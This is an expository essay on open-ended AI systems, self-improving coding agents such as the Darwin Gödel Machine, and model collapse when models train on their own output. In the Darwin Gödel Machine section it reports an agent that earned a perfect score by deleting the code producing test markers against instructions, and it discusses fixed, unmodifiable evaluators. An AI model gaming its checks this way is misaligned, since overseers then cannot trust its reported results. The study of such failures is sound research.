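Without a ranking, it is hard to tell open-ended improvement from aimless change. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a definition that uses an observer. The observer sees a system's products one at a time and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system shows novelty if

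for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, some later product will always be harder to predict than any given one. The system is learnable if

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Seeing more of the earlier products always makes a later one easier to predict. A system is open-ended for this observer if it meets both conditions.

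Suppose a student reads a laboratory's papers in order. The prediction errors below are invented, but they have the right pattern.

| Papers read so far | Error on paper 40 | Error on paper 60 | Error on paper 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 30 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The errors rise from left to right because of novelty and fall from top to bottom because the papers are learnable.

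Random noise does not meet the definition of open-endedness. Someone who watches static on a television soon learns that every pattern is equally likely, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. If a remote control kept switching at random to new kinds of noise, each switch could be a surprise, but watching the earlier channels wouldn't help anyone predict the next.

Whether an AI that plays a fixed game counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for expert players, because its successive strategies surprised them and they got better by studying it. But an oracle that already knew perfect play, and measured only how often each strategy beat it, would never find anything new. A game like Go also can't provide novelty forever. It has a finite number of positions, so there are only finitely many strategies that always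 play the same move in the same position, and one of them must be the hardest to predict.

To handle such cases, Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended up to a time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training.

Science seems to meet the definition of open-endedness. A student who knew only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers would make the later ones easier to predict. Nobody can confirm by observation that science is open-ended, because the definition requires that something harder to predict always lies ahead, and any finite record is also consistent with science running out of discoveries next year.

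Whether a system is open-ended depends heavily on the observer. Hughes and colleagues compare how a mouse, an engineering student and a superintelligent alien would see a series of aircraft designs. The mouse can't learn from the designs and the alien finds nothing new in them, so the series is open-ended only for the student. If AI systems keep producing proofs of problems like the Riemann hypothesis and nobody can follow them, the proofs will still be novel to mathematicians but no longer learnable, so the systems will no longer be open-ended for them.

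By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed data set isn't open-ended for an observer who can model that data set. People may not notice, because the data cover more than anyone can remember. Hughes and colleagues also doubt that collecting more text in advance would solve the problem. Written records rarely fully describe how inventions came about, and producing something new requires continually reacting to what came before. They recommend combining models with experiments or other outside checks.

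Like epiplexity, the definition leaves out truth. An astrological school that kept building new rules on its old ones could satisfy both conditions, so an open-ended system still needs a verifier to produce original knowledge.

### Searching without a goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested what happens when a search ignores its goal. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In the ordinary version, they scored each network by how close its robot got to the exit, then made slightly altered copies of the best ones.

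In the harder of the two mazes, heading towards the exit leads into dead ends, and the correct route first leads away from it. A robot stuck behind the last wall therefore scores better than one that has started on the correct route, so selection favours the stuck robot and eliminates the useful first steps.

Their alternative, novelty search, scores a robot by how far its final position x is from the final positions of the k most similar robots, both current ones and earlier ones in an archive:

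novelty(x) = (1/k) × the sum of the distances from x to those k positions.

Once many robots have ended up in a dead end, going there earns almost nothing, so the robots have to spread out, and eventually one reaches the exit. In results Lehman and Stanley published in 2011, searching for the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs on the hard maze, and novelty search in 39.

The maze favoured novelty search because its walls left robots few places to go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, novelty search usually failed too, since robots could keep finding new positions in the empty space outside. The researchers had also chosen to measure novelty by final position, which suits a maze. Mathematics is more like the open maze because it has an endless supply of new theorems that nobody needs. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system may get lost in obscure theorems or useless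 proteins.

Still, the experiment shows why a fixed goal can mislead. Lehman and Stanley argue that the stepping stones to a great result often don't resemble it. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for example, relied on towers of number fields that Golod and Shafarevich built in 1964 for reasons unrelated to arranging points in the plane. A search that scored number fields by how useful they were for arranging points would probably have discarded the early ones.

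### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2025, applies this idea to self-improvement. It keeps Schmidhuber's goal of a program that rewrites itself but replaces the proofs with tests and an archive. The program is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent can rewrite that code but not the model's weights. Each round goes like this:

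1. A fixed program picks parent agents from the archive.
2. A second language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a few benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

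An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and the chance of selection is proportional to this weight. An agent that solves 50% and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on the SWE-bench benchmark, a set of real problems in Python software, and for another 80 on the Polyglot benchmark, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also tried versions of the system with parts removed.

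| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad change spoiled everything that came after it. Always choosing the best agent worked better but still fell well short of the full system. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the final best agent scored below their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

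The agent improved in sensible ways, such as learning to replace a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Programmers already worked this way, so although the system produced a better tool, it did not clearly produce original knowledge.

The headline scores also somewhat overstate the system's performance. The best agent scored 38% on Polyglot, but this was on 50 tasks that were also used to select it, and it solved only 30.7% of the full benchmark. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the version in which the starting agent made all the changes.

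The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. After a switch to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, while the starting agent scored 19.0%. On Polyglot, they scored 36.8% and 35.6%, so the evolved code contributed almost nothing there.

An archive doesn't protect against a bad test. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its language model from falsely reporting that it had used a tool. Their scoring program looked for markers in the model's text. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that produced the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Another agent made real progress on the problem but scored lower. The first agent's solution is much like the Eurisko heuristic that added its own name to the list of discoverers.

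### Does improvement get easier?

The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores show that it got better at coding. Zhang and colleagues assume that this also makes it better at improving itself, because editing its own code is a coding task. Sunehag's October 2026 paper offers a stricter test of that assumption.

Let w(r) be the least work that version r needs to make an improvement of a given size with a given amount of outside information. Suppose r helps to produce a new version, r′. This is a positive recursive gain if

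w(r′) < w(r),

or if r′ can make a larger improvement than r within the same limits. The size of each improvement is measured against the version that makes it. Otherwise, a later version could pass just by starting closer to a fixed target. Sunehag speaks of recursive improvement only when such gains continue over several generations.

His own example is a catalogue that lists all sixteen four-bit words in an arbitrary order. To find 0000, a program splits the entries into those that begin with 0 and those that begin with 1, splits the first group by its second bit, and so on, keeping every group it makes. To find 1000 next, it can start with the group of words that begin with 1. Finding 0000, 1000, 1100 and 1110 in turn takes 735, 598, 525 and 484 instructions. Each search makes two more words quick to find, so each improvement is the same size but takes less work than the one before.

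The catalogue meets the criterion because Sunehag chose requests that make good use of the earlier sorting, and it soon runs out of words to sort. He also proves, more generally, that the work needed for an improvement of a given size can't keep falling forever. If the first version needs 1,000 steps, that number can fall at most 999 times, since each reduction saves at least one step. Even in a system with a strict ranking, an endless sequence of gains therefore needs larger improvements or a different amount of outside information.

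By this criterion, the evidence for the Darwin Gödel Machine is suggestive but incomplete. When modified agents made the later changes, the final score was 50%, and about 51% of the new agents could still edit code. When the starting agent made all the changes, the figures were 39% and 33%. So the modified agents were probably better at modifying agents. But these figures don't show that each generation needed less work than the last for a comparable improvement, and the run with modified agents cost more than twice as much as the other.

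Sunehag also counts human and machine work separately, because a project can speed up without any recursive gain. Suppose a team does 10 researcher-days of work per day, and its computers provide 1,000 machine-hours per day. An improvement that takes 300 researcher-days and 5,000 machine-hours needs at least 30 days. If agents cut the human work to 50 researcher-days but use 20,000 machine-hours, the minimum falls to 20 days, even though the machine work has quadrupled.

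### A fixed test and a free search

A Gödel machine changes itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement, so it can make few changes. An archive preserves variety but doesn't guarantee that anything in it will be useful. The systems that have produced results combine a fixed test with an open-ended search. AlphaEvolve keeps different kinds of programs in its database but scores them all with a function that people wrote. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps agents that do worse than their parents, but its benchmarks never change. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Lean's rules stayed fixed while Alpöge and Claude looked for an approach.

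Later versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine fix less of the search in advance. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which considers how productive all of an agent's descendants are as well as the agent's own score. This makes sense if a low-scoring agent can have excellent descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, in which the system can also edit the procedure that modifies it, which the original Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't do.

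It is less clear whether the test should change too. Yampolskiy asks whether a self-improving system must keep some parts, such as its goals and its verifier, the same in every generation, like the stretches of DNA that barely differ between species. Zhang and colleagues suggest including a part that can evaluate and stop the rest of the system but that the system can't modify. That would block tricks like deleting the markers, but the system could never learn to value anything that the fixed test leaves out. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe a compromise, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose evaluators evolve along with its agents, but only in limited periods, so that the target doesn't change constantly.

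Proof may be most useful for protecting the fixed part, because it is usually much easier to prove that a piece of code can't alter the scoring program than to prove that it will improve the system.

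## What happens when a system learns from its own output?

Training data can damage a system even when its scoring program is safe from tampering. If a model learns from text that an earlier version wrote, it copies that version's mistakes and adds its own, and the next version copies both. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and accuracy model collapse, and it happens even in a model as simple as a bell curve.

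### A bell curve that keeps narrowing

Suppose the heights of a country's men follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so about two-thirds are within 10 cm of the average. A statistician measures ten randomly chosen men, fits a bell curve to the results and throws the measurements away. She then has a computer draw ten new heights from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats.

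Each fit tends to be a little too narrow. The fitted average comes from the same ten heights, so it lies closer to them than the true average does. If the ten men happen to be tall, the fitted average moves up towards them. For a sample of n, the fitted variance (the square of the standard deviation) is therefore on average (n − 1)/n of its true value, or nine-tenths for ten men. The next round starts from the narrower curve and on average loses another tenth, so after k rounds the average variance is 100 × 0.9ᵏ.

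| Rounds | Average variance | Standard deviation in a typical run | Typical error in the fitted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9.1 cm | 3 cm |
| 5 | 59 | 5.9 cm | 6 cm |
| 10 | 35 | 3.4 cm | 8 cm |
| 20 | 12 | 1.1 cm | 9 cm |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.04 cm | 10 cm |

A typical run narrows faster than the average variance suggests, because a few runs stay wide and raise the average. The centre also wanders, since nothing pulls it back to 170. After 50 rounds, the curve typically implies that all men are within about a millimetre of the same height, and that height is off by several centimetres.

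Even if the formula is corrected for the lost tenth, the spread still shrinks to zero, and the expected distance from the original data grows without limit. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) proves both results. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) also proves that the spread vanishes, for any fixed sample size of three or more. Larger samples only slow the process. With 1,000 heights per round and the uncorrected formula, the average variance would take about 690 rounds to halve.

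### From heights to text

Shumailov and colleagues' paper was the first prominent result on the subject, and it explains why rare things disappear first. Suppose one word in 10,000 is "ravelled", and a model that has learned every word's frequency perfectly writes a text of 10,000 words. There is a 37% chance that "ravelled" won't appear in it. If it doesn't, a model that learns only from that text can't produce the word. If each new model learns only from the previous model's text, eventually a single word is left, and each word's chance of being the last one equals its original share of the text. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift.

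Real models also make other errors, because they can't represent the data exactly and their training doesn't find the best possible fit. To see how these errors add up, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. This reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34, meaning that predicting the next token became about as hard as picking from 34 equally likely tokens instead of 115. The model then read each 64-token passage of the training set and wrote the next 64 tokens. The researchers trained the next generation on this output and repeated the process.

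Later generations' perplexity worsened by at most 28 points, so they were still much better than the model before fine-tuning. Their text generally became more predictable, but it also included more passages that the original model would never have written. When asked to continue a passage about medieval church towers, the first generation mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and the fifth wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

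Each generation lost much less when it also trained on a random 10% of the original articles. The experiment probably exaggerates the narrowing a little, because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so avoids rare words.

### Keeping the old data

Developers usually keep some of their old data when they train new models. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a collection of the same size to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation got worse at predicting the original kind of story, and by the eighth, one model was writing nonsense phrases such as "Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers kept all the old stories and added the new ones, the models stayed as good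 or improved slightly.

Keeping the original stories as a fixed reference protected the models more than the larger amount of data did. In a further test, each generation learned from an equally large collection that contained only the latest model's stories, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the protection didn't depend on human authorship.

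A simplified model shows why keeping data helps. In this model, each generation fits a linear formula to the previous generation's output. Let the error of a single fit be 1.

- If new data replace old, each generation adds another 1, so the error after 100 generations is 100.
- If data accumulate, the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the collection. Its share of the squared error is 1/i², and the total 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.
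- If each generation learns from a larger collection that is entirely new, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is about 5.2 after 100 generations and has no upper limit.

Keeping the data worked less well for images. In an experiment with photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly from one generation to the next. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

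In practice, developers also collect new material from the web, where nobody can reliably tell which pages a model wrote. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) work out exactly when a bell curve fitted to such an unsorted mixture converges to the true one. For each round, they multiply the share of the new batch that is real by the new batch's share of the whole collection. The fitted curve converges if and only if the sum of these products grows without limit.

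Any constant share of real data passes this test, even 1%. A shrinking share can also pass if it shrinks slowly enough. With equal batch sizes, a share of 1/ln t in round t passes, but 1/√t does not.

But convergence can take far too long to be useful. Halving the squared error in the fitted average takes twice as much data if all of it is real, 32 times as much if 90% of each new batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if 99% is. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated pictures. It improved on its first version whenever some of the new pictures were real, but it stopped improving after a while if only a few were.

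*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting from more training data. This proof assumes that the synthetic data stay equally flawed however much data there is, whereas in Turgeman and Tirer's set-up the source of the synthetic data improves as the fit does, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. *Context Collapse* also reports the criticism that many predictions of catastrophic collapse rely on unrealistic ways of training.

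### The premise a verifier removes

A system can avoid collapse without improving. In the example with heights, the best it can do is recover the original bell curve. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) turns this into an argument against self-improvement in general.

Let P be the distribution of real text and Qₜ the distribution of text that the model produces in round t. If a share α of the training text is real and the rest comes from the model, a perfect learner ends up with

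Qₜ₊₁ = αP + (1 − α)Qₜ.

If α is a constant above zero, the model approaches P. If α is zero, the formula becomes Qₜ₊₁ = Qₜ, so even a perfect learner only reproduces itself. A real learner has only a finite sample to learn from, so it loses variety and drifts as the bell curve did. Zenil concludes that a closed loop can't produce new knowledge, and supports this with the data processing inequality.

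He also argues that the system degenerates even if α only tends to zero, which he thinks runaway self-improvement would require. This is too strong as a general claim, because his model learns only from the latest mixture. Turgeman and Tirer show that a system that keeps its old data can avoid degenerating even as the share of real data tends to zero.

The argument depends on the premise that the model's training target is its own distribution. A verifier removes this premise. If v(x) is the probability that the verifier accepts a text x, and A is the share of all texts it accepts, a model that learns perfectly from the accepted texts ends up with

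Qₜ₊₁(x) = Qₜ(x) × v(x) / A.

Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time. If a perfect verifier keeps only the correct answers, a perfect learner trained on them will solve it every time. The verifier changes what the model learns from without adding any real text.

An imperfect verifier can improve a model at first and then make it worse. Suppose the verifier accepts correct answers 90% of the time and most wrong answers 10% of the time, but always accepts one particular wrong answer, which the model initially gives 1% of the time. Correct answers rise from 20% to 93% of the model's output in three rounds. They then slowly decline, because the verifier accepts that wrong answer slightly more often than it accepts correct ones. By round 29, the model gives that wrong answer more often than the correct one.

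Zenil accepts that a perfect verifier lets a system improve without new data, as AlphaZero did. He argues that open-ended subjects have no such verifier, and that a system will exploit a learned or crude one. The example supports his warning but also shows that a flawed verifier can be very useful for a few rounds.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on verified synthetic data did much better than those trained on unverified data, and in some settings better than those trained on the full set of human-written data. But a verifier with narrow standards can cause collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows this for organisations that check synthetic data only against their own small collections. For example, a hospital that treats mostly elderly patients might reject realistic synthetic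 records of young patients, and later models would learn less and less about young patients.

Zenil also distinguishes between predicting a program's output and running the program. He thinks only running it can produce something that isn't already implicit in the training text. Some self-improving systems already do both.

### Models that set their own tasks

In methods such as STaR, people supply the problems, but in two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, a language model invents them. Rewards train the model both to write tasks and to solve them. Neither system uses human-written tasks for this training, though the base model has already learned from an enormous amount of human text.

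*Learning What to Practice* (2026) summarises how the two systems check their tasks. Absolute Zero's tasks are about small programs, which a computer runs to find the correct result. The proposer earns nothing for a task that the solver always or never gets right, and otherwise earns more for harder tasks. R-Zero writes mathematical questions, which a computer can't run, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The proposer earns the most when about half of the solver's answers match that one, and it loses points for repeating itself.

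Absolute Zero reported raising the average score of a coding model with seven billion weights by about 10 points on programming and mathematics benchmarks. R-Zero reported raising a four-billion-weight model's mathematics score by about 6.5 points. But as R-Zero's questions got harder, the accuracy of the model's most common answer fell from 79% to 63% in three rounds, so a larger share of the answers it learned from were wrong.

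*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) examined what keeps such a loop stable. The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote short Python programs and then predicted what they would print. In some runs, a filter ran each program twice and admitted it to training only if it worked and printed the same thing both times. In other runs, nearly every program was admitted. The researchers also varied the rewards. Some were based on what the programs actually printed. Others were based on the model's own answers, so the model was rewarded more when its 16 attempts at predicting a program's output agreed. The researchers repeated the experiment with a small invented programming language in which every valid program has exactly one result.

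| Rewards based on | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| Actual results | On | 71% | 61% |
| The model's own answers | On | 67% | 60% |
| Actual results | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| The model's own answers | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

Without the filter, a solver rewarded when its attempts agreed learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 training steps in Python, its attempts agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. Rewarding actual results didn't help in Python either, because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output varied from run to run, so there was no correct answer to learn. The invented language rules out such programs, and there the model rewarded for actual results stayed near its starting level.

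Surprisingly, agreement worked nearly as well as actual results when the filter was on. The model still relied on an outside check, because the filter had to run the programs. The result suggests that checking which tasks enter the loop can matter more than grading every answer correctly, at least for a small model and short programs.

When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, accuracy barely changed, though the gap between agreement and correctness during training grew from 16 to 44 percentage points. Accuracy was still 65% when the filter let through 20%, but fell to 0.4% at 40%, so developers who watched only the test score would have had little warning of the collapse.

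Even with a strict filter, learning was fast for about 160 steps and slower until about step 440, when it stopped. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks entered the training set, mainly because few were at a useful difficulty for the solver. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) finds that once a model has learned all it can from a loop's tasks, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate itself. Zenil's formula describes this situation when α is zero.

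Several successors are designed to delay this point. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, found that a model asked for varied tasks keeps producing a few familiar kinds. Its program therefore picks the subject, the number of tools and the number of steps at random before the model writes the task. DiagEvo, introduced in *Learning What to Practice*, records the recurring causes of the solver's errors and writes new questions about them. SPICE takes its questions and answers from documents, which brings in outside information. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes systems in which groups of models evaluate each other instead of themselves. This should catch individual mistakes, but it won't catch those that all the groups share.

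*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, training a model without human text or any other natural data. The system looks for programs whose output is useful for training, and runs them on a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program. The model's predictions of several natural datasets still improved steadily as the researchers used more computing for self-play. This fits the idea behind epiplexity, that computation can produce structure worth learning. But a model trained this way couldn't know particular facts about the world, such as that Paris is in France.

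Running the Python programs in these experiments is enough to show what they print, so even a perfect solver would have produced no new knowledge. The skills a model gains from this practice might still help it make discoveries elsewhere.

### Is AI making the next AI better?

AI companies also run a much larger loop, in which AI systems help their staff develop the next system. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a small, well-defined example. Anthropic has tried to measure the whole effect at its own company, and reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

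Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with the 26% figure. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, all the work together would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI also speeds up work that people lead, but the work that remains slow increasingly determines the overall pace.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI development was not yet self-sustaining. Suppose, for illustration, that each improvement helps to produce another that is 40% as large. An initial gain of 10 points then leads to 4 more, then 1.6, and so on, for a total of about 17. The feedback adds about 7 points but dies away without further human effort, like the reaction in Turing's atomic pile when the pile is below critical size. If each improvement helped to produce another at least as large,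 the process would keep going.

Faster progress alone wouldn't show that this threshold had been crossed, since more people and machines may be doing the work. Sunehag cites GitHub's count of 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Developers train new models partly on selected code from repositories like those on GitHub, so some AI-written code becomes training data for later AI.

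People and automatic tests check much of the code before anyone reuses it, and the old code remains available, which makes model collapse less likely. But the number of commits doesn't measure quality, because commits can introduce bugs as well as fix them.

People also still supply many of the tasks and checks. Scale AI, a company that provides training data, reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new projects supporting model training involved environments for reinforcement learning. Such work adds outside information to the loop.

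AI's mathematical discoveries have a less direct effect on the next AI. According to OpenAI figures cited by Sunehag, about 10,000 agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens in 88 hours to produce the proof that a forced fluid flow can blow up. The theorem doesn't make a language model cheaper to train, but it could still help if its methods make other problems easier. An early sign of this was a paper posted the next day, which used a language model to inspect the Lean proof and build on the theorem to prove a further result.

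The share of research that Claude leads doesn't show whether AI is getting better at improving AI, because Claude could lead more of the work while each improvement required more resources.
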